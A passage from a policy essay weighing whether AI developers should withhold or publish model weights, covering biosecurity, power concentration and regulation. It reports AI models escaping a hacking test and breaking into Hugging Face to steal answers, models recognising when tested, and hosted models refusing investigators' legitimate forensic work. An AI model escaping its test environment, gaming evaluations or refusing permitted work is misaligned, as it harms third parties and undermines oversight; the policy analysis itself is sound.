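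They consider publication potentially much worse than theft by a rival superpower, because it also gives the weights to terrorists, who are far more likely than a superpower to build a biological weapon. They therefore recommend security good enough to stop well-funded terrorist groups and disaffected insiders, but think it implausible that weights can be secured against the most capable states. They propose an international agreement not to release the weights of expert-level virology models. Virologists with a legitimate need could still use them through hosted access, after the provider had checked who they were.

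Hendrycks and colleagues oppose centralizing control of advanced AI in a single government project. They think rivals would probably sabotage it, and they warn that a state with a monopoly on advanced AI might become an "unshakable totalitarian regime". They also describe keeping weapons-relevant AI from terrorists as a way to gain time, which governments could use to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. But they tie the ban on release to what a model can do, not to the state of those defences. Without a condition for lifting the ban, it is closer to a permanent ban than to a pause for studying the risks.

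### What Anthropic asked for in July 2026

In July 2026 some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter defending open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and give customers more control.

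Amodei's main worry in the statement is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he considers it irrelevant to that danger whether the models are open. His second worry is misuse and badly aligned models, where he thinks open weights may carry a higher risk than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. A ban on use by American businesses would not help, since they are unlikely to be the attackers.

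Amodei asked for three measures instead: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and mandatory safety testing before release. The testing would check "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Amodei wrote that testing should settle whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger, and that it would have to be global, including China, to be effective.

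A month earlier, Amodei had proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed such tests. A government could use either power on a hosted model but could only block the release of open weights, so testing them a week after publication would be of little use.

### Why biology is the hardest case

The letter's signers argued that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic replied that the opposite is at least as likely, and gave biology as the example. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defending against it would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines.

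The argument depends on how quickly attackers and defenders can use the same model. When an attacker uses an open model to find a hole in a web browser, the browser's maker can use it to find the hole too and send out a fix. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software such as Chrome is fairly resilient. They are much less hopeful about power grids and water systems, whose operators often can't interrupt service to install a fix and may depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. Defence against a new pathogen is slower still, because someone has to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a treatment or vaccine while the pathogen copies itself. Giving both sides the same model doesn't shorten most of those steps.

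The weaker part of the argument is the claim that a model would enable an attack that otherwise wouldn't happen. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that two studies had found no significant gain from language models over ordinary internet access, and that a lack of information might not be the main obstacle to an attack. Models have improved a great deal since. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems without safeguards already outscore experts on many virology benchmarks. This is better evidence of danger than anything available in 2024, but answering questions about laboratory work is still different from growing and spreading a virus.

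### How the case looks in option-value terms

The case for holding back weights depends on some combination of a large loss if defences fail, useful learning during the wait, and a low chance that control becomes entrenched in the meantime. Supporters argue at length for the first, and most of what they write about bioweapons, critical infrastructure and irreversible release is meant to show that the loss would be very large.

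If the loss is large enough, as when it rose from 12 to 20 in the invented example, holding back the weights is right even for a developer that will learn nothing, but that developer would then never release them.

A large loss also raises the standard of evidence for a later release. Suppose the developer relies on a test that always passes a model when the defences hold, but sometimes wrongly passes one when they fail. If the loss in the example is 60, releasing after a pass is worthwhile only if the test wrongly passes the model in fewer than a quarter of the cases where the defences fail. Tse and colleagues warn that testing has become harder, partly because frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

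The case for holding back weights only partly shows that waiting would teach us what we need to know. Amodei's proposals give good reasons to think testers can find out fairly quickly what a model can do. But the example depends on learning whether society's defences will hold, and Amodei himself says that building those defences takes years in biology. That supports a long wait, which gives centralized control more time to become hard to undo. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) partly answers this problem by proposing to slow the development of new capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". This would help defenders catch up during the wait, provided that rival developers slow down too.

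The holders mostly rely on an assumption about lock-in. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would prevent any one state from monopolizing AI, but this barely applies to a government that takes control within its own borders, or to three or four companies that share the market. Amodei worries about both governments and companies seizing power with AI, and wants checks on each. None of them estimates how much withholding weights would add to the danger. Amodei also claims that openness is irrelevant to the authoritarian threat, which amounts to a counterweight effect near zero. The next section discusses this claim. If he is right, the original example favours withholding weights as long as the probability of lock-in is below 0.63, so the holders don't need that probability to be especially low.

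Advocates of holding back weights can't settle the matter by stressing how large the disaster could be, because advocates of release can do the same about entrenchment. Suppose failed defences cause a loss of 60, entrenchment causes a loss of 100, and release would prevent all of the entrenchment loss. Holding is then better only if the lock-in probability is below 23/106, or about 0.22. With the original, much smaller losses, the limit was 0.24.

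### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic sells hosted access to closed models, and free models of similar quality would take customers from it. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on open-weight models would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been the goal.

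Mandatory testing could have some of the same effect. A hosted model can pass a test with its filters and monitoring in place, whereas an open model has to be safe after users have removed them. Tse and colleagues conclude that the capability thresholds for open models may need to be lower. The same rule would therefore block open releases more often than hosted ones. That is the correct result if the danger is real, but it also benefits companies that sell hosted access.

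Anthropic's defenders can point to sacrifices the company has made. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed training. But a company can make these sacrifices for caution in general and still keep its closed business intact. The software engineer Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposed a more direct sacrifice, a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. However, someone who sincerely believed that publishing dangerous weights is irreversible would also refuse this, so a refusal isn't evidence of motive either way.

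The other side has commercial interests as well. As thezvi notes, Nvidia and many of the letter's other signers gain when the models that complement their own products become cheap. Dismissing arguments from anyone with a commercial interest would exclude most of the participants. The basic case for holding back weights also has support from some who don't sell closed models, including Z.AI. In 2026 it gave vetted security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

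The objection is stronger against the promise of a later release. A company that profits from exclusive possession of a model may keep finding reasons to study it for another year. That is a good reason to have outsiders run the tests and to set in advance what result would lead to publication.

### Counting only the added risk

The second objection is that a release should be judged only by the harm it adds. If a search engine already gives an attacker the same help, withholding the model protects nobody. Kapoor and colleagues turned this into a test of *marginal risk*, the increase in risk over existing technology, closed models or some other baseline. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and how. The analyst then describes the risk and defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defences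 could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In their own analysis, they found that open models clearly added to the problem of fake sexual images of real people, but they judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. They based that second judgement on the assumption that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By June 2026 Amodei was writing that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from his own company, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Their 2024 conclusion about software flaws is therefore a poor guide to current models, though the method still works.

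The option-value case for waiting depends on the loss a release would cause, and marginal risk is an estimate of that loss. In the original example, holding the weights back is worth 6 if waiting brings full learning, and releasing now is worth 7 − 0.4D, where D is the loss that the release itself would cause if defences failed. Releasing now is therefore better if D is below 2.5. This calculation keeps the benefits of release fixed, although an existing substitute would usually reduce those too.

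The choice of baseline often determines how risky an open model looks. It looks much riskier than hosted access if the host's safeguards work well, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they do. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Hosted access was less safe during that time than its description suggested. But a host can close such a gap after discovering it, which the publisher of open weights can't do.

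Developers now use the test in their release policies. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones, standard checks for one that matches them, and light checks for one well below. They also point out that judging releases one at a time can hide a growing risk. Suppose each new open model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by half a percentage point over the model before it. Each increase looks minor, but ten releases add five points, and nobody can withdraw the models. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Kapoor and colleagues say that their test is not a complete basis for release decisions, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits, consider the downsides of not releasing, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

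## The case for releasing weights before control hardens

People who favour early release think it's an advantage that nobody can recall published weights. Once thousands of people have copies of a capable model, a government or company that later takes control of AI can't collect them all. A developer that is still studying its model at that point may no longer be able to publish it. Releasing now therefore means accepting the lasting risk of publication to make permanent control less likely.

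In the invented example from the earlier sections, releasing leaves society 3.8 worse off than holding if control would have stayed open to challenge anyway. If control would have become entrenched during the wait, releasing leaves society better off by 2.2 + 10e, where e is again the counterweight effect. That gain is 12.2 if published weights always prevent entrenchment and 2.2 if they never do. The 2.2 is the ordinary value of publishing the model, so all of the insurance against entrenchment comes from e. Advocates of release have written much more about the danger of concentrated power than about how far open weights reduce it.

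### Markets, liberties and research

The best-known defence of open weights is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July that Microsoft hosts and Anthropic declined to sign. Its signers concede their opponents' starting point: open weights carry "real and distinct risks", published weights "are beyond the original developer's control", and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached without outsiders noticing, and that if a few closed models serve everyone, each becomes a "single point of failure".

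Most of the letter is about markets. The signers expect open weights to create competition among model developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. They also expect customers to gain control over their data and be free to run a model wherever they like. They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions and to give startups and researchers more computing power. They don't discuss a government takeover of the industry, so the letter supports the insurance argument only indirectly.

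It also doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything. More than 200 companies and organisations have now signed it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although both still depend on selling access to closed models. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions claims that OpenAI continues to lobby against open weights.

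Coin Center, a group that defends cryptocurrency, makes an argument much closer to insurance. Its paper *America Should Out-Open China* treats open AI, strong encryption and cryptocurrency as parts of one fight over whether lawful technology may exist without a point at which a government can seize control of it. The precedent is the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US plan for encryption to which the government would hold a key. Criminals and hostile states would never have chosen it, so it would have weakened security only for people who obeyed the rules. Coin Center accepts that open systems will help criminals as well as dissidents, because it sees this as part of the American constitutional bet that "concentrated power is even more dangerous than a handful of criminal syndicates".

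That bet is reasonable for fraud, theft and most hacking, where a criminal group can do only limited harm. It is much less attractive if the group can make a pandemic virus, which is what worries the other side most. Another weakness in the comparison with encryption is that the most capable AI models run only on large, expensive machines, whereas strong encryption runs on any phone and nobody needs further help to use it once the method is public.

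In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski objects that a few private companies are coming to decide who may do research on the best models, which he calls a "permissioned frontier". His example is an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski was bothered that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. He still accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and he rejects "openness at all costs".

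He proposes a research commons in which universities, companies and public bodies would share state-of-the-art models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. He concedes that even a well-funded commons couldn't match the budgets of the largest laboratories. If he is right that researchers need both the models and the computing power, publishing weights is only part of the insurance.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes a good case for open models from the customer's side. A company that uses a hosted model has only the provider's promise that its data will stay private and its access will continue, whereas with an open model both depend on the company's own machines. The essay warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies must rent essential tools from a handful of firms. It also relies on the claim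 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That was arguable in August 2025, but it is not a safe premise after what happened to Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an AI agent broke into the company's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on a company machine, then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal clusters.

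The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards and was testing them on a set of hacking problems. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) describes how the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers.

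Hugging Face needed to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, and its staff first sent it to frontier models hosted by other companies. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused much of the work because the requests had to include real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The team then ran GLM-5.2, one of Z.AI's open models, on its own hardware. The analysis took hours, while the team says it would usually take days, and the stolen credentials never left Hugging Face's systems.

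Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

The incident shows that restrictions on hosted models can delay a defender in an emergency. It also shows that a weaker model can be useful against stronger ones, since GLM-5.2 helped investigators reconstruct an attack by more advanced models. But the refusals came from filters, and a provider could exempt verified investigators from them without publishing any weights. Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an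 attack. Using an open model also kept the attack data in house, which an exemption from the filters alone would not have done.

The case is also limited as evidence because GLM-5.2 was already public, so it shows the value of having some good open model, not of publishing a more dangerous one. Hugging Face had the staff and chips to run the model at short notice, which most hospitals and small firms don't. And although keeping the weights of OpenAI's prototype private did not prevent its attack, the company could afterwards deactivate the prototype and restrict researchers' access to it, which would have been impossible with a published model.

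Nobody's control was entrenched, either. When one company's models refused, Hugging Face switched to another model within the same investigation. The switch was easy because the substitute was open, which is a small piece of evidence that open weights limit a provider's power. We can't infer from this whether they would also limit the power of a government that controlled the data centres.

### The objection from chips

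In August 2026, Dario Amodei argued in a post on X that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons that have little to do with regulation. He pointed to scaling laws, the regular pattern by which models improve as developers use more computing power to build them. He wrote that open weights "do help some" but are "nowhere near a sufficient solution". In his view, they shift power towards whoever has the most computing power and chips, roughly the frontier laboratories and perhaps the hardware makers.

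Amodei runs a company that competes with open models, but critics of the large technology companies have reached a similar conclusion. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) argues that even a fully open model doesn't let people take part meaningfully while a few firms own the means to train and run it. David Widder had already made this argument in *Nature* with Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West.

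The Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends running its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, Kimi K3, on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing (*Kimi K3*, 2026). Very few organisations own a system that large.

The recommendation is for serving the model efficiently, but the minimum is much lower. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 chips or eight comparable AMD chips, and several machines for heavy traffic. AMD (2026) confirmed that eight of its chips were enough. Hyperstack (2026), a cloud company, ran the model on 32 older Nvidia chips that rent for $64 an hour in total. Renting them all year would cost about $560,000, which a university or a mid-sized company could afford but almost no household could.

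The hardware objection is correct but easy to overstate. Thousands of organisations could run Kimi K3, far more than the few companies that can train a model like it. But most of them would rent the hardware, and a cloud company can turn a customer away, or a government can order it to. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes the same point about Kimi K3 in a welfare model of release policy: a person or group gains access only when both the weights and everything needed to use them are available.

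How much open weights help therefore depends on the kind of power involved. A company may have economic power over its customers' prices and terms. A government may have political power to decide who can use AI at all. The ability to build the next model is a third kind of power, and over time it may determine who holds the other two.

### Prices and the freedom to leave

The evidence that open models act as a counterweight is strongest for economic power. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites findings that open models cost about six times less to deploy, yet closed models account for 80 percent of use and 95 percent of revenue. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) reports a newer estimate from Mozilla, where he is chief technology officer, that open models now account for about a third of the world's AI work and about 4 percent of the revenue.

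Revenue figures understate how much open models matter, because a cheaper competitor always has a smaller share of revenue than of use. By Mozilla's figures, a unit of work on an open model brings in about a twelfth as much as the same unit on a closed one. Users keep much of that difference. Lee and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that cloud companies also have to compete to serve open models, because anyone may host them.

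However, cheap alternatives haven't kept the leading closed companies small. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. Open models were improving quickly during that period, so many customers evidently still pay more for the best model.

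Open weights also make it easier to leave a provider. Krikorian advises developers to keep a second, open model ready even if they mainly use a closed one. But he thinks power is moving from the model to the software around it, which controls what the model can see, remember and do. A customer whose records and working habits are tied to one company's software may find it hard to leave even if an equally good model is free to download.

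Small models derived from larger ones depend least, of everything in the open ecosystem, on the owners of big data centres. Many run on a laptop. According to AI Frontiers, by August 2025 developers had shared more than 38,000 models built on Mistral's, 140,000 on Meta's Llama and 160,000 on Alibaba's Qwen. These numbers show that developers are experimenting a great deal, but most of the models are probably minor variants, and all of them exist only because a large company published the original.

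Lee and colleagues studied the software that makes this possible. They examined 7,681 accepted changes to llama.cpp, a free program that runs compressed models on ordinary computers. The program now supports 17 kinds of hardware, including chips from Apple, Intel, Qualcomm and Huawei, which have little or no share of the cloud market. In this case, open weights do spread business beyond the usual suppliers.

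They also found that corporate influence had grown. Volunteers and other individuals made about 65 percent of the changes in the project's early months but only about 30 percent by 2026. Nvidia's hardware received nearly twice as many changes as second-place Apple's, and the founding team joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Lee and colleagues conclude that local use widens participation while moving control to chipmakers and distributors. This limits the counterweight, but it is less serious than dependence on a hosted model, because a distributor can steer what people use next but can't switch off what they already have.

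### When a government gives the order

A government can quickly take away access to a hosted model, as users found in June 2026. After US officials received reports that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, even inside the United States and even as an Anthropic employee. Anthropic then disabled Fable 5 for all users worldwide, according to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*.

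Although the restriction was temporary, Kahn says it helped prompt the British government to study how losing American models would affect Britain's economy and security. Coin Center cites a Reuters report that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, asked diplomats to play down foreign worries about AI "kill switches". A restriction like this could not have removed an open model from machines abroad. This is the best evidence that open weights reduce political power, and it concerns one government's power over people in other countries.

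How much a country gains from open weights depends on its chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a world divided into a "Compute North" that has chips for training models, a "Compute South" that has chips only for running them, and a "Compute Desert" that has neither. Open weights help the second group most, because those countries can run models they could not have built. Countries without chips have to send their data elsewhere to use a model, whether or not its weights are public.

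In July, Amodei claimed that openness is irrelevant to the danger of an authoritarian government building the most powerful AI. This is partly right, because a published model doesn't prevent any government from training a stronger one. But it can reduce what that government can do to others, since they would still have a capable model for their own defence and wouldn't depend on that government for access to one.

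Open weights offer less protection against a government at home. A future monopolist would not have to find every copy of a model if it controlled the machines that run them. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) repeats the standard reasons why chips are easier to regulate than software: chips are easy to detect and count, access to them can be denied, and few companies make them. Advocates of release are right that nobody can confiscate the weights, but a government that took over the country's large data centres would leave citizens able to run only the models that fit on their own computers.

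Those small models would still be useful. A newspaper or an opposition party could use them to search leaked documents or translate foreign reports without a provider watching. But the government would be running many copies of a much better model, so the small ones probably wouldn't prevent entrenchment on their own.

Open weights may even spread their developers' values. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) points out that the makers of an open model still choose the values they train into it. Skilled users can retrain the model, but most people will use it unchanged. Coin Center worries about this because the most advanced open models come from China, and it wants American companies to release more of their own.

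### Building the next model

Releasing weights does least to spread the power to build new models. Konwinski estimates that training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and a copy of the previous model doesn't provide the chips or money to train the next one. AI Frontiers supports openness at the frontier but concedes that only a few rich firms may be able to build such models, and that they may share them only for a time.

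Published weights do pass on some of this ability. Late in the development of Kimi K3, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on kernel optimization, which means rewriting low-level code so that chips run it faster. Anyone who downloads the finished model can use it for the same work. But the benefit is largest for those with many chips, and the leading laboratories have better models. Moonshot AI ranks its own Kimi K3 behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

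*BlockTrain* suggests that networks of smaller groups could train capable models together if developers could divide the work into pieces that consumer hardware can handle. That would do more to prevent a monopoly than any single release would, but the paper has not shown that it works for frontier models.

Released weights also offer less protection against centralized control as they age. A copy made in 2026 will still run in 2030, but whoever controls AI by then will have much better models. To keep the same protection, society would need a new release with every generation of models. Each release would add to the risk of misuse and would require a developer still willing and free to publish.

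### What the insurance is worth

A single estimate of e can cover the different kinds of power. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the loss of 10 from entrenchment consists of 2 from economic power, 4 from political power and 4 from a monopoly on building new models, and that release would remove half of the first loss, a quarter of the second and a tenth of the third. Release then removes 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4 of the 10, so e is 0.24. Holding is better if the lock-in probability is below 3.8/8.4, or about 0.45, which is nearly twice the limit that applies if release prevents entrenchment completely.

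These shares are guesses, but most of the evidence suggests a low e for the kinds of control that would be hardest to end. An advocate of releasing a dangerous model immediately therefore needs to believe that entrenchment is quite likely during the wait. If a model could do little harm, the developer loses very little by not waiting, so release is the better choice even if it provides no protection.

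Advocates could also try to raise e. Giving startups and researchers more computing power, as requested in the July letter, would do this, and so would Konwinski's commons, because each would give more people access to chips as well as weights. A government that wanted to guard against a monopoly might do more by paying for university data centres than by persuading one more company to publish its weights.

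Amodei would look to institutions for that protection instead. He compares fair regulation to the courts, which can seem elitist but defend vulnerable people better than mob justice. He says Anthropic tries to support rules that burden the leading companies and spare smaller ones, such as a California law that exempts developers below $500 million. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, replied that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

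Rules can limit what the owners of the largest data centres may do with them, which published copies of a model can't. But rules work only while somebody enforces them fairly. Commey notes that keeping a model under its developer's control can also bring permanent losses, for instance through political capture. His baseline sets those losses at zero but includes a penalty for open release because it can't be recalled. He varies the figure for losses under developer control in other runs. Anyone who wants early release as insurance would start from a higher figure, because a published copy keeps working even if the regulator is captured.

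## The case for committing to neither and preparing for both

Society could also put off both choices and use the time to prepare for either. In the three-action example, this was the best plan by a wide margin, provided nothing went wrong during the wait. But companies will finish new models in the meantime, and supporters of this approach disagree about what should happen to the weights. Two legal scholars, who say very little about weights, want governments to build expertise. The blogger Scott Alexander would let companies keep publishing weights until the first serious harm. A think tank in Brussels would hold back the most capable models until there was good evidence that releasing them was safe.

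### Building the capacity to regulate later

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but quickly build the capacity to regulate it well. The two work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and they start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years somebody will develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
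2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good or harm they will cause, or how best to govern them.
3. Because the technology will have military as well as civilian uses, some government oversight is inevitable.
4. The institutions for that oversight take years to build, so a government that starts once the technology has arrived will start too late.

Preparation is urgent because of the fourth assumption. If a government could assemble a competent regulator in a month, it would lose nothing by waiting until it needed one.

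The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. They argue that a 5 percent chance of improving the outcome of such an important invention justifies the cost of a measure many times over, even if there is a 95 percent chance that the money will be wasted.

Most of their list concerns information. Companies would report sensitive test results and security measures to a federal office and publish the rest. An earlier US proposal of this kind, which the government abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Auditors would check whether companies followed their own safety plans. Employees who told the right agency about a serious danger would have legal protection even if their employer had broken no law. Winter and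 Bullock also want the government to set voluntary security standards that make model weights harder to steal, to pay for more testing, and to hire more experts than it needs today.

Supporters of this approach prefer rules that an agency can update. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold fairly quickly, whereas California would have needed a new law.

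Winter and Bullock's argument about state laws is close to the economists' method. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban largely because it would have been hard to undo. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress probably would not have repealed the ban or replaced the lost state rules with federal ones. If Congress leaves state laws alone for now, it can still override them once it has settled on a federal rule. Winter and Bullock want Congress to replace state rules one for one when it does, for example by replacing state transparency duties with federal ones in the same bill.

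If Congress can't repeal a ban, it may also fail to override a bad state law. Winter and Bullock reply that Congress usually overrides state law as part of a wider federal law. That is true, but burdensome state rules could still last until Congress agrees on such a law.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, applied the argument to the draft Great American AI Act. The draft would have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models, along with powers over audits and transparency. It would also have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" how companies develop AI models. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written. Winter and Bullock's essay mostly leaves out this kind of tradeoff. They expect taxpayers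 to pay for preparation, but the draft would have given up state laws, which are options too, in exchange for a stronger federal office.

The biggest gap in Winter and Bullock's plan is that it doesn't address whether companies should publish weights. They do mention that a company can delay releasing a dangerous closed model, provided nobody has already stolen it. A government that waits until regulation is clearly necessary can still order changes to a hosted model, but not to one whose weights are already public. The plan therefore preserves a government's options for hosted models, and it also helps companies that would rather face a competent regulator than a panicking one. Someone who accepts all four assumptions still has to decide what should happen to open weights in the meantime.

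### Reacting after the first harm

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Alexander argues for letting companies continue to publish weights. He doubts that open weights can last, and would be shocked if no disaster led to a ban. But he sees value in AI that belongs to its user, and thinks a campaign for an immediate ban would fail and use up all the political influence of people who worry about AI.

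His argument assumes that the public resents paying to prevent a disaster but demands drastic action after the first small one, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He concludes that advocates should use their influence on prevention only where waiting for what he calls the "first foreshock" would be too late.

Alexander applies this test to three dangers. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI requires early action, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, and the research needed to prevent this could take years. He thinks hacking doesn't require early action, because he expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with open models and the government to ban such models long before the internet collapses. Bioterrorism frightens him more, but he notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks Wikipedia lists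 is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an attacker who would have killed one person with anthrax will kill two, and the government will then act.

He doesn't think the danger of a takeover justifies a ban on open weights either. Nobody yet knows how to align AI, so hobbyists aren't undermining a solution that the large companies already have. If the companies do find one, he expects them to have about six months to prepare before open models catch up.

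Alexander himself gives the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while models are only slightly helpful. The first attack would then be a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone attempts a noticeable AI-assisted attack once every two years on average, and that models take six months to go from slightly to extremely helpful. If attempts occur at random, there is about a 78 percent chance that none will happen during those six months. If AI also makes attempts eight times as frequent, the chance of getting no warning falls to about 14 percent. Alexander does expect AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, which could answer the counterargument, but he gives no evidence for it. He also thinks hacking alone would alarm people enough. That is doubtful, because a government may respond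 to a wave of hacking by improving software security and doing nothing about biology.

A warning also has to lead to action before developers publish much more dangerous models. If they release a better model every three months and a ban takes nine months to pass, three more will come out between the first attack and the ban, and the ban won't recall any of them.

The events of 2026 give Alexander's political theory mixed support. *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (Framework by Settra, 2026) reports that members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of the Hugging Face break-in becoming known. But none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The break-in did little lasting damage, so we can't infer from it how Congress would react to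 deaths. Bullock dates the shift in US policy to April, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. A demonstration was enough to change officials' minds before any disaster, which suggests that Alexander underestimates what people who want early action could achieve.

His approach keeps open models available for now to everyone who uses or builds them. It also accepts deaths in the first attack, which he admits may sound callous. Users of open models may be worse off later too, since a frightened government could do more than stop new releases. It could take over the industry, and waiting for the first harm would then have led to centralized control.

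### Opening models in proportion to the evidence

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose *tiered release*, in which the evidence that a model is safe determines how openly its developer may share it. They reject the idea of waiting for clear evidence of harm. Most models would stay fully open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was still valuable to science, only researchers whose credentials the developer had checked could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank give access only to approved researchers. Others could experiment in a *sandbox*, where they could use the model without getting its weights.

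The recommended form of evidence is a *safety case*, which the UK's AI Security Institute has been developing. In a safety case, a developer makes precise claims about the model's safety, presents test results and other evidence, and explains how the evidence supports the claims. Independent institutes would set the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

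This reverses the burden of proof in Alexander's plan, where publication continues until something goes wrong. Both sides expect the public to react strongly to the first harm. Alexander relies on that reaction, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel worry in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that it will be too strong and that "one misuse could end openness altogether". If they are right, restricting a few models now could help keep most models open later.

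The tier for approved downloads is riskier than it looks because one leak has the same result as full publication. LLaMA 1 leaked even though Meta had offered it only to researchers who applied. Sandboxes are much safer against leaks because the weights stay with the host, but the host can withdraw access, so for an outside researcher a sandbox is closer to hosted access than to owning a copy.

Deciding how much evidence is enough is also hard. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from the RAND Corporation. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without expert help, but they covered different kinds of AI and differed on how urgent the danger was. Two competent institutes could likewise put the same model in different tiers.

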